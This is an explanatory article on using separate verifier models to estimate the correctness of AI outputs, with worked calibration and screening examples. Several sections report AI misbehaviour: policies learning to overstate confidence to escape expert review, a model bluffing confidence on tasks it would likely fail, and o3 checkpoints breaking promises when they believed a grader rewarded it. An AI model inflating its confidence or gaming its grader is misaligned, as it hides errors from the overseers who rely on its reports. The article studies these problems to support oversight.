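# Separate verifier models as estimators of whether an AI model's output is correct

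## What a correctness estimator is and how its accuracy is measured

A correctness estimator is a program that takes a task and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The estimators described here are language models that judge the output of another language model. They are most useful where a model writes answers faster than qualified people can check them, because accurate probabilities would let those people focus on the answers most likely to be wrong.

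The model being judged is the *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for whatever chooses the actions. The policy, often still in training, receives a task x and produces an output y. Experts could say whether y is correct, but they have time to check only a small share of outputs. A *verifier* is a separate model that reads x and y, without seeing the right answer, and returns a score v(x,y) between 0 and 1. The score estimates P(correct | x,y), the probability that the output is correct given the task and the output. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "correctness model" for any system that produces this estimate, by any method.

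The verifier bases its estimate on the finished output. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this estimate from those based on the question alone or on a partly written answer. An estimate based on the question alone can identify hard questions, but it is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question.

Verifiers come in several designs. An *outcome verifier* learns from whole outputs labelled correct or incorrect and returns one score per output. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) trained one on grade-school arithmetic. A *reward model*, as defined in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), scores how well an output fits human preferences, so its raw score need not be a probability of correctness. A *generative verifier* gives its verdict as text, usually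 after writing out its reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the score is the probability the verifier assigns to the word "Yes".

### Which tasks need a verifier

Many tasks don't need a verifier model. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) calls a domain verifiable if a deterministic procedure can decide whether an answer is right, and gives the example of Lean, a program that checks formally written proofs step by step. Exam questions can be checked with an answer key, and code can be checked, less completely, with a test suite. A verifier model becomes useful when no such check is available.

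Research mathematics written in ordinary prose is such a case. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI's chief scientist believed that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to potential holes in at least one, Scientific American reported. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, so paid graders of AI-written proofs met at Harvard for two days of intensive review to speed up the process, according to Scientific American.

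For some tasks, experts disagree about what counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on such tasks. The best available measure of correctness is then something like the share of competent judges who would accept the output.

There is an awkward consequence for the evidence. To measure a verifier, an experimenter has to know which outputs are correct, so most experiments use tasks that already have an automatic checker and simply withhold the answer from the verifier. The checkers in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) are typical:

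- exact comparison of answer strings
- Math-Verify, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions
- a small language model that holds the answer key
- running code against test cases

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, say they chose problems with objective answers to simulate settings that have none. They expect their findings to extend to any domain where people can reliably define and check correctness. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation for the tasks where a verifier would be most useful.

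The checkers also make mistakes, so some of the errors recorded against a verifier will be errors in the labels. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by final answer only, so a solution that reached the right number through flawed reasoning counted as correct. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that unit tests taken from real code repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem. *Veritas* (2026) counts a checker as reliable only if it both accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. Testing this means running the checker on solutions whose correctness someone has established independently.

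### Ranking and calibration

A verifier *ranks* well if it tends to give correct outputs higher scores than incorrect ones. It is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are correct. Good ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers or deciding which output an expert should read first. If the scores are also calibrated, the expert can use them to estimate how many errors remain in the unread outputs and decide when to stop.

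The ten invented outputs below, half of them correct, are enough to compute all the usual measures by hand.

| Output | Score | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.85 | yes | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.65 | no | 0.4225 |
| E | 0.55 | yes | 0.2025 |
| F | 0.45 | no | 0.2025 |
| G | 0.35 | yes | 0.4225 |
| H | 0.25 | no | 0.0625 |
| I | 0.15 | no | 0.0225 |
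| J | 0.05 | no | 0.0025 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five correct and five incorrect outputs make 25 such pairs. Three are in the wrong order (D scores above E and G, and F scores above G), so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

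The *true positive rate* (TPR) and *true negative rate* (TNR), which statisticians also call sensitivity and specificity, describe a verifier that has to accept or reject each output. TPR is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and TNR is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. "Positive" means correct throughout. Both rates depend on the cut-off. If the verifier accepts everything scored 0.5 or more, it accepts four of the five correct outputs and rejects four of the five incorrect ones, so both rates are 0.8. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises TPR to 1.0 but reduces TNR to 0.6.

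The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the score and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower Brier score is better. The last column of the table sums to 1.425, so the Brier score is 0.1425.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration by sorting the outputs into bins by score and comparing, within each bin, the average score with the share correct:

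ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − average score(b)|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total number of outputs. With five bins of width 0.2, each bin holds two outputs. A and B average 0.9 and are both correct, so their bin has a gap of 0.1. The gaps in the remaining bins, going down the table, are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Every bin has the same weight, so the ECE is the mean of the five gaps, 0.12.

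### What a low calibration error can hide

A verifier can have perfect calibration without being able to identify a single error. If half of the outputs are correct and the verifier gives every output a score of 0.5, its expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly 0. The same is true at any base accuracy (the share of the policy's outputs that are correct before any filtering) if every score equals that accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a constant score of 0.7 for a model that is right 70% of the time.

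Halving all ten scores produces the opposite failure. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the scores are now far too low.

| Estimator | ECE (five bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier above | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| The same scores, halved | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| A constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE can penalise a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. Suppose these are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster reports each one exactly. Almost surely no two forecasts are the same, so unbinned ECE compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an error close to zero on a large sample. Selecting verifiers by ECE alone therefore rewards vague forecasts. The Brier score does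 not have this defect, because reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. But it mixes calibration with informativeness, so the constant guess in the table has the worst Brier score of the three even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Binning helps with the single-outcome problem, but it makes the ECE depend on the number of bins. For the same verifier and the same ten outputs, the ECE is 0 with one bin, 0.05 with two, 0.12 with five, and 0.31 with ten, where each output has its own bin. Ten bins is a common choice, used for instance in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), and it does little harm with thousands of outputs. With the few dozen labels that experts might supply, the error from binning can be larger than the calibration error being measured. The number of bins can matter even in large samples. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from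 Calibration* (2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bins could change the conclusion about which of two models was better calibrated.

Real verifiers can also rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues trained a correctness model on one set of exam questions and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It ranked the new answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its ECE was 0.105. They then refitted only the map from score to probability, using 5% of the new dataset, and the ECE dropped to 0.031 while the AUROC stayed at 0.896. The gap was larger in their test on database queries written by the model Llama3.1-8B. Asking a language model whether the answer was correct, and using its probability of "yes" as the score, gave an AUROC of 0.891 but an ECE of 0.352. This kind of poor calibration is easy to fix with fresh labels, but no order-preserving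 change to the scores can improve a poor ranking.

A verifier's skill at choosing the best of several attempts is an even weaker guide to the accuracy of its scores. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers of software-engineering work that produced similar gains when used to choose the best attempt, 4.7% and 4.5%. Their AUROCs differed by 0.095, and one had three times the calibration error of the other. Choosing the best attempt tests only which one the verifier ranks first, whereas screening relies on all of its scores.

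### A screening example

If a policy has a base accuracy of 90%, 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct and 100 are incorrect. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 rejects 45 of the correct outputs and 80 of the incorrect ones. An expert who reads all 125 rejected outputs therefore finds 80 errors (64%), compared with about 12 in 125 outputs drawn at random. Of the 875 accepted outputs, 20 (2.3%) are incorrect, compared with 10% before screening.

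The next example keeps the same TPR but lowers the TNR to 0.17, the value Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B as a verifier of mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The same verifier had a TNR of 0.68 on solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so a verifier's TNR on one policy's solutions does not carry over to another's.

| Of 1,000 outputs, 900 correct | TNR 0.80 | TNR 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
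| Correct outputs rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected | 80 | 17 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 64% | 27% |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 20 | 83 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 2.3% | 8.8% |

The weaker verifier still helps the expert find errors, since a rejected output is almost three times as likely to be wrong as a random one. But its acceptances are almost no help, because 8.8% of accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of all the policy's outputs.

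The share of outputs that a verifier accepts is also a poor estimate of how many are correct. The two verifiers accept 87.5% and 93.8%, and the truth is 90% both times. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical correction:

base accuracy = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

It returns 90% in both cases. But with the weaker verifier the divisor is only 0.12, so an error of one percentage point in the accepted share becomes an error of about eight points in the result.

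What a rejection means depends on the base accuracy too. By Bayes' rule, with a for base accuracy,

share of rejections that are real errors = (1 − a)·TNR / [(1 − a)·TNR + a·(1 − TPR)]

If only 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the better verifier rejects 25 correct outputs and 400 incorrect ones, so 94% of the outputs it rejects are incorrect, compared with 64% when 900 are correct. Even if its TPR and TNR stay the same, a calibrated verifier would therefore have to give its rejected outputs an average score of about 0.06 when the policy is right half the time and 0.36 when the policy is right 90% of the time.

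## Why the estimate is taken away from the policy

The easiest way to get a probability is to have the policy output one with its answer, since nobody then has to train or run a second model. This number is the policy's *self-reported confidence*. Using it to decide which outputs an expert reads creates a problem, because the policy's reward can then depend on the number as well as the answer.

### How review rewards overconfidence

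Suppose experts read only the outputs with a reported confidence below 0.8. Unread outputs are accepted and earn a reward of 1, while outputs that experts read earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Now take an output with a 60% chance of being correct.

1. If the policy reports 0.6, an expert reads the output, and the expected reward is 0.6.
2. If the policy reports 0.8 or more, nobody reads it, and the reward is 1.
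3. The confident report therefore earns 0.4 more on average. For an output with probability p of being correct, the gain is 1 − p, so the pressure to overstate is strongest on the outputs most likely to be wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned more reward more frequent. Over many episodes the reports drift above 0.8, and the experts run out of outputs to read while the errors are still there.

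The policy doesn't have to plan or deceive for this to happen. Training reinforces confident reports as it would any other behavior that raises reward. The argument holds only if review can lower the reward. If experts corrected the errors and the policy earned full reward for the corrected version, both reports would earn 1 and the pressure to overstate would disappear.

One remedy is to reward the policy for accurate confidence too. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) models this approach, building on earlier work by Craig Boutilier on experts who have a stake in the decisions they advise on. In the model, an agent privately knows the probability p that its action will succeed, and it reports a number r. Under the Brier score, the agent loses an average of β(r − p)² for inaccuracy, and it gains γ if the action is approved.

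If the cut-off for approval is 0.8, an agent with a lower p gains by reporting 0.8 whenever γ is larger than β(0.8 − p)². With β = 1 and γ = 0.01, this holds for every p between 0.7 and 0.8. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the approval rule that serves the principal best makes truthful reporting suboptimal, unless approval is worth so much that no cut-off could separate good actions from bad ones.

They also show that the principal can compensate by raising the cut-off until the penalty for exaggerating equals the value of approval. In this example, that cut-off is 0.9. Only agents with a p of at least 0.8 then find it worthwhile to report 0.9, so the right actions get approved. But this requires knowing the ratio γ/β, which nobody knows for a trained neural network. It also fails once γ exceeds 4% of β, because the cut-off would have to be above 1. Even when the right actions get approved,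 agents report every p between 0.8 and 0.9 as 0.9, so an expert can't tell from the reports how many errors remain among the approved outputs.

The risk of losing a user's trust may not be enough to keep an agent's confidence reports honest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a game in which an agent earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it. The user decides whether to delegate after seeing a report of high or low confidence. If she does not delegate, she does not learn whether the agent would have succeeded. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believes that the reports are honest, she attributes a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent can bluff without losing her trust.

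Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true probability of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this, because the model had been given the correct probabilities. They estimate that the model's way of reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, which even a user who understood the agent's strategy could not recover. The experiment shows how a model responds to an incentive in a game, but it doesn't measure how quickly training would instil the same habit.

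Letting the policy decide when to escalate causes problems even when it has a good estimate of its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) told eight models their accuracy in each scenario and recorded how often they escalated rather than acted. Escalation rates differed widely between models at the same accuracy. Four of the models, including GPT-5-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, had fitted escalation rates of at least 50% even at 91% accuracy. A policy's request for review therefore reflects both its estimate of its accuracy and its general tendency to act or escalate. If a separate verifier provides the score, the experts can choose the cut-off for review themselves.

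### What a proper scoring rule changes

A separate verifier can learn from a loss that depends only on its score and on whether the output was correct, not on whether the score sends the output to an expert. The loss also has to be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means its expected value is best only when the verifier's score equals the true probability that the output is correct.

The Brier score meets this condition, and the proof takes one line. If an output is correct with probability p and the verifier gives it the score v, then

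expected loss = p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the score, and (v − p)² is zero only when v = p, so the expected loss is lowest when the score equals p. For an output with p = 0.6, a score of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, while scores of 0.3 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.33.

Some natural-looking losses are not strictly proper. Suppose an output has probability p = 0.6 of being correct and the model's estimate is v. With the absolute error |v − y|, where y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2v. This is lowest at v = 1, so training would push the estimate from 60% up to certainty. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is strictly proper. Xiao and colleagues trained their correctness models with it and, without later adjustment, generally got calibration errors of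 about 0.03 or less on the kind of data used in training.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't give the verifier knowledge it lacks. If a verifier can't distinguish a subtle error from a correct proof, the best it can do is give both the average accuracy of outputs that look like them. The argument also assumes that whether an output gets labeled doesn't depend on its score. If experts label only low-scoring outputs, the verifier never learns about the errors it accepted, so some labels have to come from a random sample. Developers can also bring back the incentive to misreport by choosing the verifier that sends the fewest outputs to experts. This selects for overconfidence even if every candidate was trained with a proper scoring rule.

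### When the verifier's score becomes the reward

All this concerns how the verifier learns. The policy is learning too, and if its reward depends on the verifier's score, the incentive returns as pressure to please the verifier. The score on any output is the true probability of correctness plus some error. Training that raises the average score can do so through more correct outputs, or through outputs on which the verifier errs upwards. The policy no longer writes the number, but it writes everything that the verifier reads. (How far such exploitation goes in practice is a matter for the later section on calibration during training.)

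This can happen even if the verifier is not the official reward. If a verifier's score replaces the self-report in the example with the 0.8 cut-off, an output that scores 0.8 still escapes review and still earns 1. Separation makes a high score harder to get, because the policy has to produce a convincing answer instead of just stating a number. One way to remove the link between score and reward entirely is to reward the policy only on outputs that experts picked at random, and to exclude verifier-selected outputs from its training, but this leaves fewer labelled outputs to train on.

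There is some evidence that long training teaches models to follow whoever grades them. This evidence is hard to obtain because a policy that follows the grader and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that those beliefs drive its behaviour. Their definition of a grader includes reward models in training and monitors in deployment, so a correctness verifier would count.

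They fine-tune two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. The documents for the other copy swap these preferences. The measure is then

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when users prefer it

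The grader's preferences must conflict with the users'. In preliminary trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that changed its style could have been trying to serve users.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. This held whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

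The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), extends the test from coding style to honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader rewards the opposite of what OpenAI's leadership wants.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
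|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest if it believes the opposite. A second evaluation, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The method also passed a sanity check on models that an outside group had trained to cheat on tests. On coding style, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

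This is a single training run, and the grader in the documents scored code rather than estimating the probability that an answer was correct. Still, a policy that has learned to follow its grader's judgment would probably follow a verifier's too if it has learned that the verifier's score counts. On outputs that the verifier misjudges, getting a high score would then conflict with being correct.

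### Whether the policy has inside information

Taking the estimate away from the policy might also lose information. Perhaps a model's internal activations differ when it is guessing, in a way that doesn't show in the text of its answer. A separate verifier that has only the text would then always be at a disadvantage.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They had models answer in free text and used another model, given the answer key, to grade the answers. Then they fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open-weight models of nearly the same size, to predict which answers were correct. Each model learned to predict the correctness of its own answers and the other's, using about 10,000 graded examples for each set of answers, and was tested on about 3,500 new questions. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other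 it also saw the response.

| Judged model | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

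In Xiao and colleagues' lead comparison, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy without seeing the response, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. AUROC doesn't have this problem. By that measure, Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Qwen's correctness (0.763 against 0.732), but Llama had no advantage in predicting its own.

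When the models could see the response, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, and also better at judging Qwen's. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly. A predictor's own competence mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers. Calibration was about equally good in all eight cases, with an ECE between 0.025 and 0.029.

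Fine-tuning might have hidden some native self-knowledge, so five smaller models also judged their own and one another's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It reached an AUROC of 0.844 on Mistral-7B's answers, while Mistral-7B reached 0.633 on the same answers. Qwen3-8B's lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers, perhaps because models tend to miss their own errors.

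Asking a model to check its own work is unreliable in other ways too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared such self-checks with a signal that takes less compute, the length-adjusted probability the model had already given its chosen option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, the self-check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it lowered TinyLlama-1.1B's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, whether the self-check helped or hurt depended on how the request was worded.

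### One predictor for many policies

If a model can predict whether its own answers are correct little better than another model can, there is no need to train a separate predictor for every policy. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and gave it the name of the model that produced each answer. The table compares this shared predictor with the judged models' own confidence and with predictors trained on a single model's answers. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were not among the eight models used in training.

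| Judged model | Source of the estimate | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | its own confidence | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| | shared predictor | 0.822 | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on its own record | 0.814 | 0.035 | 0.835 |
| | shared predictor | 0.834 | 0.021 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | its own confidence | 0.682 | 0.042 | 0.643 |
| | predictor trained on its record | 0.787 | 0.026 | 0.853 |
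| | shared predictor | 0.800 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | its own confidence | 0.870 | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| | predictor trained on its record | 0.873 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| | shared predictor | 0.871 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The self-reports here come from the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The model was not trained for this task, whereas the predictors were, so their wide margin over Llama3-70B's own confidence reflects training as much as the choice of judge. The single-model predictors are the fairer comparison. Over the eight models in its training data, the shared predictor beat them by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC, with an improvement for every model. ECE was almost the same (0.024 against 0.026).

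The gain was larger for deciding which answers to let through. At a tolerated error rate of 5%, the shared predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than a single-model predictor.

The predictor's performance depended little on knowing which model had given the answer. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the model's name reduced accuracy from 0.789 to 0.763 and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned was general information about which questions are hard and which answers are likely to be right.

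The predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. After training on MMLU, it still ranked answers well on TriviaQA, but its scores were poorly calibrated until the researchers refitted them on 5% of the new data. The refit also raised accuracy from 0.828 to 0.844, matching a predictor trained on TriviaQA from the start. Training on both datasets together raised accuracy and AUROC on both, but for Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA the ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.029 after training on TriviaQA alone. A screening system applied to a new kind of task therefore needs some new labels even if the policy hasn't changed.

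### Private signals where models disagree

Such tests could miss real inside information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. An outside model can therefore predict a policy's success from signs of whether it would succeed itself. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

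To investigate the overlap, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Each probe predicted whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded before any answer was generated. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read those of a different model processing the same question. On the full test sets, reading the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues.

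Ashuach and colleagues then kept only the test questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now predicted better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the advantage closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1. In a rerun that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the outsiders were ahead by 0.004 to 0.011.

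The advantage on factual questions was absent in the earliest layers and grew with depth. That fits the idea that the private signal reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory. The difficulty of a mathematical problem, by contrast, is mostly visible in the problem itself, so any competent reader can detect it.

The experiment's results are limited by its use of only those questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. On these questions, the outsider's own success means the other model is wrong, so any sign of that success misleads the outsider and puts it at a disadvantage. Selecting the questions also requires the very labels that a verifier is supposed to do without. The experiment is good evidence that private information about factual recall exists, but a poor guide to how much a screening system would lose by ignoring it. The full test sets, which show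 no consistent loss, are a better guide to that.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, find an insider's advantage of a different kind. They gave models short descriptions of, say, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the patient has heart disease, with an explanation. A second model then had to predict what the first would answer for a slightly different patient. They measured how many of its mistakes the explanation removed:

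gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A model's own explanation was more useful than one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This held in all five families tested, with differences ranging from 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.

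This doesn't contradict the findings on correctness, because Mayne and colleagues measured how well an explanation predicts behaviour. A model that diagnoses heart disease in everyone over 60 can explain its rule perfectly, and an observer can then predict all its answers, including the wrong ones. A policy can give the best available explanation of how it reaches its answers and still have no special access to whether they are right.

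The studies suggest that a capable separate verifier that can read the answer judges correctness almost as well as the policy itself, and that any shortfall is most likely to be on obscure facts. The verifier could reduce that shortfall by reading the policy's activations as well as its text, but the policy's training could then distort the activations too. None of these experiments trained a policy under an incentive to look confident, so they show self-knowledge under favourable conditions.

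### Checking against an outside source

A separate checker can also look up obscure facts. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a fixed program, rather than a trained model, that extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's answer and compares them with chemical databases. Its trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. When treated as the probability that the model's claim was correct, this score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the confidence the models stated in words. Refitting the trust score on half of the data reduced its ECE to 0.060 on the other half.

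The comparison favours the external checker, but that checker could look up reference values, which a verifier in the sense used here cannot do. The result supports the value of outside information where the policy's memory is weakest. The models' errors on molecular formulas rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for recent ones. Asking the models to criticise their own answers without tools did not appreciably improve any type of claim, and on formation energies it made 55 correct answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones.

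Even a database can mislead a checker if its values measure something slightly different from what the model reports. The reference values for band gaps, an electronic property of materials, came from a calculation method that gives lower figures than experiments do, while the models tended to quote experimental values. A naive comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct.

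## Outcome verifiers and reward models trained on labelled outputs

Reference databases cover only a few kinds of claim, so for most tasks a verifier has to learn from outputs that a person or program has labelled right or wrong. The standard method dates from 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

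### How to train an outcome verifier

The policy in their experiment was a GPT-3 model, and the procedure had five steps.

1. Fine-tune the policy for two passes through the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions. With more passes, its attempts at the same problem become too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to every training problem, 750,000 in all.
3. Label each solution z = 1 if its final answer matches the answer key, and z = 0 otherwise. *V-STaR* (2024), in its summary of Cobbe and colleagues' recipe, writes each example as a triple of problem, solution and label.
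4. Copy the policy to make the verifier, and add a scoring head, a small component that turns the language model's output into a single number. The head here has only two parameters, which scale and shift the model's raw output for one reserved vocabulary item.
5. Train the verifier for one pass through the labelled solutions, so that its score v moves towards z.

The usual loss for the last step is cross-entropy:

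loss = −[z log v + (1 − z) log(1 − v)]

A score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error (v − z)², which is the Brier score for a single output, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. After training, the verifier can score solutions to new problems.

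The verifier did better when it learned to give a score after every token (a word or part of a word) instead of only at the end. The end-only version learned faster at first but soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring throughout pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than just memorise the final answers. They offer a similar explanation for why using a verifier brought no benefit when there were few training problems. All correct solutions to a problem share the same final answer, so a verifier can learn that answer without learning to recognise sound reasoning. 1,000 expert labels spread over 1,000 problems would therefore probably teach a verifier more than 1,000 expert labels on ten problems.

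With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy, with a verifier picking from 100 of its solutions, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter policy that answered once. A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse signs of error rather than check the solution thoroughly. Results improved as the number of candidate solutions per problem rose to about 400 and then declined, probably because a wider search finds more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

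### What the labels leave out

A label based on the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid, and in a mathematical proof the reasoning is all there is to judge. One of Cobbe and colleagues' examples has the right answer but a faulty explanation, and their verifier gave it a low score. That score was a mistake according to the label, although most readers would agree with it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether such a solution should count as correct depends on the designer's goal, and that if the goal is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

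In harder subjects, models commonly reach the right final answer through a flawed derivation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had 18 experts annotate model-written solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. The experts found this in 16.98% of the responses. The benchmark keeps only responses on which a checking model contradicted itself over eight attempts, so the share among ordinary responses may be lower.

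Wang and colleagues also gave models the reference answer and tested how well they could judge these responses. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built for checking answers, judged the final answer correctly 88.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.3% when a response also needed a sound derivation to count as correct. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode fell only from 90.2% to 88.1%. A verifier without the reference answer would face a harder task than either model did.

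Because of this flaw, a verifier's score can overstate the probability that an output is sound. Suppose a verifier is perfectly calibrated against final-answer labels and, at every score, one in ten right answers comes from faulty reasoning. Then 80% of outputs scored 0.8 have the right answer, but only 72% also have sound reasoning. Testing on more labels from the same answer key would show zero calibration error, so finding the gap requires reading the reasoning.

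Automatic checkers also reject correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) examined responses that one rule-based checker had marked incorrect in a large mathematics dataset, and found that 38.5% of them were correct. The main cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, which the checker's rules couldn't match. A verifier trained on these labels learns to give low scores to correct answers written this way.

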